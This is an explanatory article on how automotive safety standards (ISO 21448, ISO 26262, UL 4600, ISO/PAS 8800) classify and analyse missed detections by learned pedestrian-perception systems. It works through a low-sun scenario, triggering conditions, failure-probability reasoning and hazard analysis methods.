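# Performance insufficiencies and triggering conditions: how ISO 21448 and UL 4600 treat the failures of learned perception

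## How a perception system can fail without a fault

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of road-vehicle safety that covers harm from systems working as built. Its main standard is ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An older ISO standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from broken parts and design mistakes. UL 4600, from the American body UL Standards & Engagement, sets out how to argue that a vehicle driving without human supervision is acceptably safe. SOTIF matters most where a vehicle relies on trained neural networks to find other road users, because such a network can miss a person even when nothing in the car is broken.

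A hypothetical self-driving car is heading west at 50 km/h late on a winter afternoon, with the sun a few degrees above the road. Forty metres ahead, an old man in a grey coat steps slowly off the kerb. Glare washes out most of the contrast around him in the camera image. The pedestrian-detection network gives his part of the image a score of 0.31, below the 0.5 threshold for reporting a person, so it reports nobody and the car drives on. A technician who took the car apart afterwards would find no fault in the camera or processor, and would find that the software had carried out every calculation as specified.

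CBS News reported a crash in partly similar circumstances in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, a 71-year-old woman had left her car to help direct traffic around vehicles that had already collided in blinding sun glare. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives under a human's supervision, struck and killed her. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 that covered about 2.4 million cars. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency is investigating the software's failure to detect when poor visibility had degraded its own performance and to warn the driver. NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and in July 2026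 it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Nobody has established that the car in Rimrock was free of hardware and software faults, so the crash is comparable only in its circumstances.

### What learned perception does

A perception system turns sensor readings into a list of the objects around the car. In a common arrangement, the camera sends images, for example 20 per second, to a detector. The detector is a neural network that draws a box around each patch resembling a pedestrian, a car or a cyclist and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. A tracker then links the boxes from one image to the next, so that a pedestrian whom the detector loses and finds again remains one pedestrian with a position and a speed. The tracker also discards boxes that appear in only one image. The planner uses the remaining tracks to decide whether to steer, brake or continue.

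Programmers write the code that runs the detector, but the rule that separates a pedestrian from a bush comes from training. An optimisation procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels people have put on example images. If few of those images show people against a low sun, the detector may perform poorly in that light without any line of code being at fault.

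The detector can miss a pedestrian who is present (a false negative) or report a pedestrian or other object that is not there (a false positive). In ISO 21448's example of a false positive, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes (ISO, 2022). Changing the score threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a threshold of 0.3 the detector would have reported the old man, but also some litter bins and shadows, and braking hard for a shadow can injure people in the car behind. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes a better detector, a better sensor or a second source of information.

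### The two older categories

ISO 26262 sorts the failures of vehicle electronics into two groups. One group, random hardware failures, comes from physical faults such as a cracked solder joint or a worn memory cell. No one can predict when such a failure will occur, but *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for users of Ansys' safety-analysis software, describes these failures as following a probability distribution, with rates that engineers can predict reasonably well. The usual unit is the FIT ("failure in time"), one failure in a billion hours. If a chip has a constant failure rate λ, the probability that it fails within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λt). A chip rated at 100 FIT therefore has about one chance in a thousand of failing in 10,000 hours of driving.

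Systematic failures originate in a mistake of specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. For example, a software counter that overflows after 49 days of continuous running will overflow in every car that runs that long. According to the entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a tester can reproduce such a failure at will by recreating the conditions, and only a change to the design, production process, operating procedures or documentation eliminates it. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety consultancy exida, recounts that the committees behind the functional-safety standards decided to include random failures in the probability calculation and leave systematic ones out. Engineers instead deal with bugs through reviews, tests and disciplined development, which ISO 26262 makes stricter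 as the risk grows, on a scale of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels from A to D.

Both categories assume a correct function from which the system deviates. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current vocabulary of ISO 26262, limits the standard to hazards from the "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. In the first edition, ISO (2011) stated more bluntly that the standard "does not address the nominal performance" of such systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong with them. The 2018 revision dropped that sentence from the scope but kept the limit. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO explains that anyone who applies ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is itself safe.

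That assumption is fair for an airbag. Engineers can specify and test the deceleration at which the bag must fire and how many milliseconds it has to do so. ISO 21448 excludes airbags and stability control because developers already have trusted methods for them. But no one can specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so a team can implement its network flawlessly and still not know whether it will detect an old man in a grey coat.

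### The terms of ISO 21448

ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are either performance insufficiencies or insufficiencies of specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. ISO's examples are limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation. An insufficiency of specification contributes in the same way, but the problem is in the specification, which may be incomplete. In one of ISO's examples, the system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. The low-sun case could be either: a performance insufficiency if the developers required detection at 40 metres against a low sun and the camera could not deliver it, or an insufficiency of specification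 if they never considered low sun. Many real cases will involve both. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could also be considered systematic faults.

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction leading towards hazardous behaviour. It can be a single event or several conditions that build up gradually. It can also occur well inside the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which a driving system is specified to work. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for NHTSA, describes a car driving within its ODD, on a highway in good weather, when it reaches a stretch of road where glare exceeds the limits of its front camera.

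ISO 21448 also has separate terms for the wrong output of one element and the behaviour of the whole vehicle. An output insufficiency is the wrong output an element, such as the detector, produces when a triggering condition activates that element's insufficiency. Hazardous behaviour is something the vehicle does, such as swerving or failing to brake. Neither term has its own entry in the definitions in clause 3. ISO explains output insufficiency in a note and leaves developers to decide which behaviour counts as hazardous when they write their acceptance criteria, the standards by which they judge whether a level of risk is reasonable.

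Because the definitions depend on one another, ISO calls low sun a "potential triggering condition", even if it degrades camera images, until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour in the particular system being analysed. Until then, the detector's weakness is likewise only a "potential" insufficiency. An analysis therefore begins with a long list of potential conditions and insufficiencies, which testing has to confirm or rule out.

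The definitions have a second branch, which matters for cars with a supervising driver. An insufficiency also counts if it leaves the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when the system requires constant attention. ISO gives an example with two insufficiencies and two triggering conditions. The car follows an incorrect path because its sensing goes wrong, and at the same time a camera that should detect an inattentive driver fails to do so. Harm requires both failures and an inattentive driver.

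### From low sun to harm

At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres a second. If it takes 0.3 seconds to respond to a confirmed pedestrian and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 16 metres. With the old man 40 metres away, the perception system has roughly 1.7 seconds to find him, or 34 images at 20 images a second.

The low sun, perhaps together with the grey coat, is the triggering condition. It activates a performance insufficiency: the camera cannot capture detail next to so bright a source, and the detector does poorly on faint outlines. The result is an output insufficiency, an image with no box around the man. Even ten such images are harmless if the detector recovers in time. If it recovers only when the man is 12 metres away, the planner receives an empty road until then and plans correctly for it. The car then brakes too late and hits him at about 30 km/h.

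Whether the detector's error affects braking depends on the rest of the car. If the camera is the only sensor that can find pedestrians, its weakness would be a single-point functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, because it leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the car also has a radar that can trigger braking by itself, the camera's weakness becomes a multiple-point insufficiency, because the car fails to brake only if the radar misses the pedestrian too. This arrangement works well as long as the same conditions do not defeat both sensors.

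The late braking is the hazardous behaviour, and the hazard is the potential source of harm it creates. Harm follows only if the hazard occurs in a scenario where someone can be hurt, here a man in the lane, and nobody regains control in time, as a supervising driver might by braking or the man might by jumping back. ISO treats the man's presence and the lack of control as contributing factors and uses the word "source" only for the hazard.

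Nothing in this sequence wears out, so no component's data sheet gives a failure rate for it. The frequency of the full sequence depends on how often low sun, a slow pedestrian and a westbound street coincide, and on how well the detector performs when they do. The pedestrian's risk therefore changes with the latitude, the season and the street plan, whereas a chip's FIT value stays roughly the same from one city to the next.

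### Known and unknown scenarios

Developers can work on the low-sun scenario only once they know about it. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them and whether the developers know about them.

| | Vehicle behaves hazardously | Vehicle copes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers know the scenario** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Developers do not know it** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

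The old man's street belongs to Area 3 until someone thinks of low sun. A test drive, a simulation, an analysis session or an accident moves it to Area 2. If the developers then fit a better camera, or restrict the function at that hour, and demonstrate that the measure works, it moves to Area 1. Developers do not search for Area 4. The industry experts interviewed by Becker and colleagues agreed that developers are unlikely ever to empty Area 3, and whatever stays there adds to the residual risk, which is what remains after all safety measures. This part of the risk is also the hardest to quantify, because nobody can list what is in Area 3.

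Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 organise this movement into a loop. The developers specify and design the function (clause 5), identify its hazards and decide how much risk may remain (6), and search for potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions (7). If the system's response is not acceptable, they modify the system, restrict its use, hand authority back to the driver or take steps against misuse (8), then return to clause 5 to update the specification. Once the response looks acceptable, they define a verification and validation strategy (9), evaluate the known scenarios (10) and the unknown ones (11), and decide whether the evidence supports a release (12). After release, they monitor the vehicles on the road and resolve any issues that arise (13).

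### The standards and their current status

ISO first issued its SOTIF guidance in 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448, a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. It covered Levels 1 and 2 of SAE International's driving automation scale, where the car helps to steer and control its speed while a human watches the road. ISO published the full standard in June 2022, extending it to every level of automation, including cars that need no driver. ISO also revised the definitions and added the clause on operation. The older terms still appear in the literature. Becker and colleagues (2020), for example, use "triggering event" for triggering condition, "performance limitation" for performance insufficiency and "unsafe" for hazardous.

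ISO 21448 expressly covers the insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence. It excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and cyberattacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes eye damage from laser sensors, which has a separate standard.

ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, but it will not be published soon. The project reached stage 20.20, the start of study on a working draft, on 3 July 2026. Its published scope repeats the 2022 text, and the 2022 edition applies until ISO finishes the revision.

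UL 4600 is newer and has been revised faster. UL published the first edition in April 2020 and the second on 15 March 2022. The third edition, still the latest, came out in March 2023 and added autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard's central requirement is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

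UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it leaves the vigilance of human drivers out of scope. Both standards therefore apply to a robotaxi, but a car like the one in Rimrock, whose driver was supposed to be watching, comes under ISO 21448 and falls largely outside UL 4600.

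## Deciding whether a missed detection is a fault, a bug or an insufficiency

After a collision on the low-sun street, the developers would have the recorded images and a log showing a score of 0.31. They would first have to establish what kind of failure had occurred, because that determines which standard applies, which tests are worth running and whether they can put a failure probability in the safety case. A cracked solder joint, an indexing mistake in the software and a network that performs poorly in glare can all leave the same part of the image without a bounding box.

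The three categories in common use come from Annex B.2 of ISO/PAS 21448:2019, which concerns emergency braking systems that brake for no reason. They are hardware failures, systematic software failures, and unintended behaviour due to performance limitations. Developers control hardware failures through Part 5 of ISO 26262 and software failures through Part 6. ISO describes the failures caused by performance limitations as a different group from those in ISO 26262, and names neural networks among the object-recognition algorithms these limitations affect. These categories do not exactly match ISO 26262's division into random and systematic failures. For example, a chip layout mistake counts as a hardware failure in Annex B.2, but it is systematic and has no failure rate.

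### Five questions to ask in order

The scopes of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 imply that an investigator should rule out faults before considering other causes. This requires the raw sensor recording, the exact software release and a second computer known to be free of faults.

1. Was the hardware sound? Test the camera, then replay the recorded image on the healthy computer with the released software and weights. If the pedestrian scores well above the threshold there but did not in the car, suspect a hardware fault and check the car's memory and error logs.
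2. Does the code compute the network that the developers trained? Run the same image through an independent implementation, such as the framework they used for training. A difference larger than rounding error points to a bug.
3. Was the car inside its ODD? If it was not, find out why the system was driving there. ISO 21448 treats a driver who switches the system on outside the ODD as a case of direct misuse, which can itself be a triggering condition.
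4. Did the specification require a detection in these conditions? If it did, the shortfall is a performance insufficiency. If it left the conditions out or described them too vaguely to test, the shortfall is an insufficiency of specification.
5. Where did the weakness come from? Look at the training images, the labels, the design of the network and the choice of sensor, because the remedy depends on the origin.

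An investigator should work through all five questions even after finding a problem at the first, since a fault and an insufficiency can combine. In the low-sun case, the healthy computer and the training framework would both give 0.31 again. The street and the hour were inside the ODD. The answer to the fourth question depends on whether anyone had required detection at 40 metres against a low sun, and the investigator could start on the fifth by counting the low-sun images in the training set.

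### Hard cases

The easiest of the hard cases is a bit flip in the stored weights, in which a charged particle strikes a memory cell and turns a 0 into a 1. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, gives such "single event upsets" as an example of random error. The effect depends on the bit. In a weight of 0.5 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the last bit changes the value by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Until the computer reloads its weights, the damaged network gives the same wrong answer to the same image every time, so a repeatable error in one car does not prove that there is a bug. The replay on a second computer does distinguish this fault from a bug. However, if the flip happened on the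 developers' server before release, every car received the damaged file, and the fault is systematic. If a tiny change in one weight moved a pedestrian's score from 0.501 to 0.499, the network was already close to missing that pedestrian, so the investigator should record an insufficiency as well as a fault.

An error in the inference code, the software that runs the trained network in the car, is a bug and belongs under Part 6 of ISO 26262. Such a bug can be hard to recognise. Suppose the camera supplies each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and the code passes them on as blue, green, red. The network will probably still find many pedestrians, because it relies heavily on shape, so the car will seem to have a mediocre detector, but more training images would not fix the bug. A bug in the training software is harder to classify, because the faulty code never reaches the car.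 Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accepts that developers can apply the established methods for safe software to the training platform as well as the one in the car. On that view, the mistake in the training script is a systematic fault, and the resulting weak network has an insufficiency.

Mislabelled training images are more disputed. Suppose the labelling guide requires annotators to draw a box around everyone who is at least half visible, but some annotators skip people standing behind parked cars. The network learns to treat such people as background. This looks like a fault because someone departed from a written instruction and a better process would have prevented it. It also looks like an insufficiency, because Burton counts limitations in the training data among the causes of insufficiencies. One wrong label among a million can rarely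 explain a particular miss, and the miss may remain after the label is corrected and the network retrained.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes the disagreement worse. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that "failure", "error" and "fault" have no consistent meaning across standards. It adopts definitions from the software-engineering vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is its manifestation in the software. Burton starts from an older model of dependability in which the fault comes first and causes an erroneous state. An annotator's slip is therefore an error under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definitions, but the cause of an error in Burton's model. The practical answer is to record both a process fault in the labelling, which needs an audit of the other labels, and an insufficiency in the network, which needs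 new tests with half-hidden pedestrians. If the wrong labels are in the test set, they also distort the measured failure rate. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that developers who ignore the quality of their test data can overestimate the system's safety.

When a whole class of object is missing from the training data, the type of insufficiency depends on the specification. If the developers required the detector to find wheelchair users but collected no images of them, the car has a performance insufficiency caused by incomplete data. If nobody thought of wheelchair users, it has an insufficiency of specification, like the uncommon road sign in ISO's example. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" could support either classification because it doesn't say whether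 wheelchair users count as pedestrians. Burton says that developers need to refine such a requirement until it defines who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of concealment the system must detect them, and how many consecutive misses are tolerable.

Mud on the camera lens fits best as a triggering condition. The camera's electronics still work, and ISO 21448 allows the description of a scene to include the state of the vehicle itself, such as its tyre pressure. The standard also says that the optical properties of the windscreen can matter to SOTIF. The insufficiency is that the system can neither detect objects through the mud nor detect that its view is blocked. There was also a hardware fault if the lens stayed dirty because the washer pump's motor had burnt out, and a bug if a coding mistake had disabled the car's software for detecting a blocked lens.

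A missed detection in rain within the ODD is the standard case of a performance insufficiency, provided that the specification gives a limit. A car that must work in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour but misses pedestrians at 6 falls short of its requirement. If the ODD specifies only "light rain", the developers and the assessor may disagree about whether 6 millimetres an hour counts, and the specification is insufficient. ISO's table of scopes places the effects of weather under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. This is reasonable because rain can blur the image and can also get into a connector and short it. In rain beyond the ODD, the detector's accuracy matters less than whether the car detected that it had left the ODD.

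### The argument that an insufficiency is a bug

In the introduction to ISO 21448:2022, ISO concedes that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults." It separates insufficiencies from faults because the measures against insufficiencies are specific to ISO 21448 and complement those of ISO 26262. ISO therefore distinguishes the two by how developers address them, without claiming that they differ in nature.

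There is a good case for dropping the boundary between a bug and an insufficiency. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, Pai (2025) points out that a network that has stopped learning is a fixed mathematical function. The same image always produces the same output, so the network's answers are systematic, whether right or wrong. Kläs and colleagues likewise say that learned components fail systematically, as other software does. The low-sun miss also meets the usual test for a systematic failure, because a tester can reproduce it at will and only a change to the design, such as a new training run or a better camera, will remove it. Someone who accepts this could call the weights a very long program and each miss a bug in it.

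Delseny and colleagues disagree with part of this. They describe machine-learning models as stochastic by nature, subject to random as well as systematic errors, and conclude that current software standards do not apply to them. The two views differ less than they appear to. Chance affects which images the developers collect and, in most training procedures, the starting weights and the order of the examples, so another training run would produce a network with somewhat different weaknesses. Once the developers have frozen one network and installed it in a car, the calculation itself contains nothing random, and Pai's description is accurate.

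The better argument for a separate category is that an insufficiency can't be repaired the way a bug can. A programmer who finds the swapped colours can change one line, explain why the change is correct and test that nothing else depended on the old code. Nobody can correct the score of 0.31 this way, because it results from millions of weights acting together. The developers can add low-sun images and retrain, but retraining changes weights throughout the network, so the new version may miss a pedestrian that the old one detected.

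A bug is also a departure from a specification, and Burton notes that only the most trivial uses of machine learning have a complete one. Developers instead limit how often the network may be wrong. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that must find the sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path. A detector that misses the sign in one such frame in 25 meets that requirement, so a single miss cannot show that it violates its specification, whereas a single wrong result from an ordinary sorting routine reveals a bug.

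On balance, ISO's compromise is sensible. "Systematic" fairly describes how a trained network errs. But a team that treated the network's insufficiencies as ordinary software faults would rely on code reviews and unit tests, and the low-sun detector would pass both.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the errors of AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, addresses both malfunctions and insufficiencies of AI in safety-related vehicle functions. Its scope includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, which is close to the three-way list of 2019. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends the concepts of ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. According to UL, the adapted clauses come from Parts 4, 6 and 8, which cover the system, its software and supporting processes.

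In Hawkins's example, the detector has to satisfy ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and what Hawkins calls "classic systematic faults", and the example assumes that other work has dealt with both. All the remaining effort goes into insufficiencies: defining the inputs the network will meet, setting error limits, specifying the data and testing the result. The word "classic" leaves open whether a weakness in the weights is a newer kind of systematic fault.

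ISO/PAS 8800 also covers functions that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 is for functions that rely on complex sensors to be aware of their surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800, alongside only ISO 26262, to a learned estimator of a battery's remaining charge. Such an estimator can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, much as a pedestrian detector can, which suggests that the insufficiency comes as much from the learning as from the difficulty of perception.

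ISO 21448 explains how a triggering condition activates an insufficiency. The main addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is a causal model of where an AI system's insufficiencies come from, which developers use to derive safety requirements and countermeasures. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on data, which includes a safety analysis intended to find gaps and errors in the dataset that could weaken the trained network.

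Burton had published a similar causal model two years earlier. It begins with limitations in the training data or the network's architecture, which leave insufficiencies in the trained model. Certain inputs, the triggering conditions, cause these insufficiencies to produce erroneous outputs. A post-processing stage may catch the error, for example by comparing the output with a redundant calculation or by rejecting an input unlike anything in the training data. A safety-related failure occurs only if this stage does not compensate enough and the system can then act unsafely. On the low-sun street, the limitation might be a shortage of low-sun training images, and the post-processing stage might be a tracker that cannot restore a pedestrian who was never detected.

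Developers can intervene at each link, for example by collecting the missing images during design or adding a check that runs while the car is driving. Burton treats faults in the computer and software that execute the network as a parallel chain and leaves them to ISO 26262. Burton's model is a way of organising evidence, and he reports no experiment that measures how often each cause leads to a miss. For a particular miss, the first link is often the hardest to establish, because the only direct test is to change the data, retrain and see whether the miss disappears.

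The boundary may move again. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and a new edition of the ISO 26262 vocabulary has been a working draft since March 2026.

### Perception parts with no safety integrity level

A perception part rated QM ("quality management") under ISO 26262 may still need further safety analysis. Developers using that standard rate each hazardous event by the severity of the injury (S), how often the situation arises (E, for exposure) and how easily people can control it (C). The combination gives an integrity level from A to D or, where the risk is low, a QM rating, which means that ordinary quality processes are enough to satisfy that standard.

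*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2026) describes a counterexample. A car is designed to offer hands-off driving only on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road alongside a motorway for the motorway itself, so the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts and lets go of the wheel. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

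For an unintended activation of this kind, their ISO 26262 analysis assigns severity S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), exposure E2 (low) and controllability C2 (normally controllable), which results in a QM rating. They attribute this rating to the driver's responsibility for using the feature only where it is allowed, but the rating table they reproduce gives QM for S2, E2 and C2 regardless. At the highest exposure, E4, the same severity and controllability would give level B. Their SOTIF analysis of the same error also assigns S2 and C2 but does not use exposure at this stage. Because severity and controllability are both above zero, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk.

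The example shows that a part can correctly be rated QM and still have an insufficiency that injures someone, because the rating concerns how much rigour developers should apply against malfunctions. It does not establish everything the paper's title claims, since Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the residual risk would exceed the acceptance criterion and give no data on how often the perception software makes this mistake.

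### The number that each category allows

For random hardware failures, engineers can calculate a rate per hour and compare it with a target. For level D, the highest, Part 5 of ISO 26262 gives a target of less than 10⁻⁸ safety goal violations per hour on average from random hardware failures, which is 10 FIT (failures per billion hours). If every failure of a 100-FIT chip were dangerous, the car's safety mechanisms would have to catch more than 90% of them for the chip alone to stay below the target.

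Software faults have no such target, so the safety case instead contains process evidence such as review records, test results and coverage measurements. Pai describes the same practice in aviation, where software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call for more rigorous development as the consequences of failure get worse. This evidence can justify confidence, but there is no accepted way to convert it into a number of failures per hour.

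A trained network is deterministic too, yet it can have a failure probability in use, because the world chooses its inputs. A printed map with one wrong street misleads everyone who relies on it there, and the share of journeys it spoils depends on how many people go that way. Pai expresses the same idea as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

P(failure) = Σ w(*x*) · P(*x*)

Here w(*x*) is 1 if the network gives a wrong answer to input *x* and 0 if it gives the right one, and P(*x*) is the probability of encountering *x*. The network determines every w(*x*), so the only randomness is in which inputs it encounters. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses an equivalent formula and equates the result with the probability of failure on demand, a measure from the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508.

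Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector fails to find a pedestrian in time in 2% of encounters against a low sun and in 0.001% of all others. In a city where 2% of encounters happen against a low sun, it fails in about 41 of every 100,000 encounters. In a city where the share is 0.5%, the same detector with identical weights fails in about 11. These rates are per encounter, so comparing them with an hourly hardware target also requires the number of pedestrians the car meets in an hour.

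The same reasoning would give ordinary software a failure probability, since a bug also becomes active only when certain inputs arrive. Kläs and colleagues accept this and propose estimating the probability for learned components in particular, because these are likely to contain many remaining faults and there are developed techniques for estimating how often operation will activate them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also finds that its statistical methods largely apply to any underlying technology, though it asks for extra care with machine learning, for example over overfitting. The convention of not assigning software a failure probability is therefore partly a judgement about what is practical.

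Pai draws a fault tree for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The tree is a diagram of the combinations of events that could make the warning fail. Following normal practice, it includes random hardware failures and leaves out errors in conventional software. Pai then adds insufficient performance of the learned sign detector as a separate event with its own probability, which the reasoning above allows, and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

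The probability is only as accurate as the estimate of P(*x*), and Burton says nobody can characterise that distribution perfectly for a system as complex as a self-driving car. Any measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate on the road, and it can be badly off if the test images contain too few of the conditions that cause misses. Developers also need a limit to compare it with. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but can ask a person to take over.

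## Finding the triggering conditions of a learned detector

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 calls for developers to search systematically for potential triggering conditions, such as low sun, and for the insufficiencies those conditions might activate. The standard divides this analysis into planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse, but lets developers choose their methods. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) states that there is no mature method yet for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

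### The task in five steps

In the 2019 text, ISO suggests running two analyses in parallel. One starts from the known limits of the components and identifies scenarios that would expose them. The other starts from the environment and foreseeable misuse and identifies the parts of the system that would perform poorly. For a pedestrian detector, the work has five steps.

1. List the capability limits. The camera has a limited range of brightness and a limited resolution at distance. The network has seen few examples of some kinds of people, and the tracker discards boxes that appear in only one image.
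2. List the scenario factors. ISO's categories include weather, glare, poor reflections, vibration, interference from other cars' sensors, road layout and the behaviour of other road users.
3. Combine the two lists. Each pairing raises a question, such as whether low sun exceeds the camera's brightness range. ISO mentions that a heavy woollen coat can affect ultrasonic sensors, but the same coat may make no difference to a camera.
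4. Test whether the condition really activates the insufficiency.
5. Record the condition precisely enough for another team to repeat the test.

The fourth step, establishing that a "potential" triggering condition is a real one, requires a comparison. Suppose a test car approaches a mannequin in a grey coat 200 times under even cloud and 200 times against a low sun, with everything else the same. If the tracker confirms the mannequin in time on 198 of the cloudy approaches and 171 of the sunny ones, low sun clearly contributes to the failures.

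Recordings of ordinary traffic are weaker evidence than simulation of what triggers a detector's failures, because a low winter sun often coincides with rush hour and wet roads, and either could be the cause. In a simulator, engineers can avoid this problem by changing the sun and nothing else. Neurohr (2023) takes this approach in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, generating synthetic data in the driving simulator CARLA and then calculating the causal effect of a condition.

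Developers then judge whether the car's response to the condition is acceptable. The 2019 text requires that the probability of a hazardous event be below the validation target and that no scenario be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. ISO's example is a structure that makes an emergency braking system brake excessively every time. A fleet might fail the second requirement even if its cars very rarely encounter such a structure.

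### Rewriting a vague entry

The first entry in a list of triggering conditions is often something like "poor light", which is too vague to test. It could mean dusk, a tunnel exit, oncoming headlights or low sun, and each may expose a different weakness. The low-sun case could be written as the following entry, with illustrative values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sun | 2–8° above the horizon, within 15° of the camera's axis, no cloud in front of it |
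| Pedestrian | Adult stepping off the kerb at 0.5–1 m/s, in clothing within 10% of the background's brightness |
| Car and road | 40–50 km/h, straight dry street, clean windscreen |
| Suspected insufficiency | Camera loses detail near a bright source; few low-sun images in the training data |
| Output insufficiency | No confirmed track when the car is 20 metres from the pedestrian |
| Hazardous behaviour | Car brakes too late or not at all |
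| Test | 200 approaches spread across these ranges, and 200 under even cloud |

The 20-metre limit comes from the car's stopping distance of about 16 metres at 50 km/h, plus a small margin.

The range of a triggering condition, such as how heavy the rain is, matters as much as its name. In the doctoral thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) studied a vehicle detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The detector missed only slightly more vehicles in rain than in sunshine. Adee attributes the small difference to the recordings, which may have contained only light rain, and asks for data from heavy rain. A team that had listed only "rain" could have ruled it out before testing the detector in heavy rain.

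A single limit can also be too strict. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines sensor noise in driving models that process both images and language. Using one noise limit for all situations was too conservative in four of the six scenarios. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on how often noise leads to the more severe errors, because two kinds of noise can cause the same average error but very different risks.

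Developers also should not assume that a result for one row of the list holds for another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns learned lidar detection, reviews earlier work on performance targets and finds none that examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

### Guide words and STPA

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a long-established analytical method from the chemical industry. A team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than", to each function of a system. For the function "report each pedestrian's position", "no" means the detector never reports a pedestrian who is present, "more" means it reports one who does not exist, and "late" means it reports one only at a distance of 12 metres. The team then asks what could cause each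 deviation. The guide words make it harder to overlook a type of error, but people still have to supply the causes. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) publishes HAZOP results and a list of guide words for causes, though it deals with faults rather than performance insufficiencies.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. Even if every component works, a controller can give a dangerous command or omit a necessary one because its picture of the world is wrong. In the low-sun case, for example, the planner does not brake because its picture shows an empty road.

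An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, actuators, sensors and the process they control. For each command, the team asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it wrongly, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The dangerous cases are called "unsafe control actions". Finally, the team describes loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could happen.

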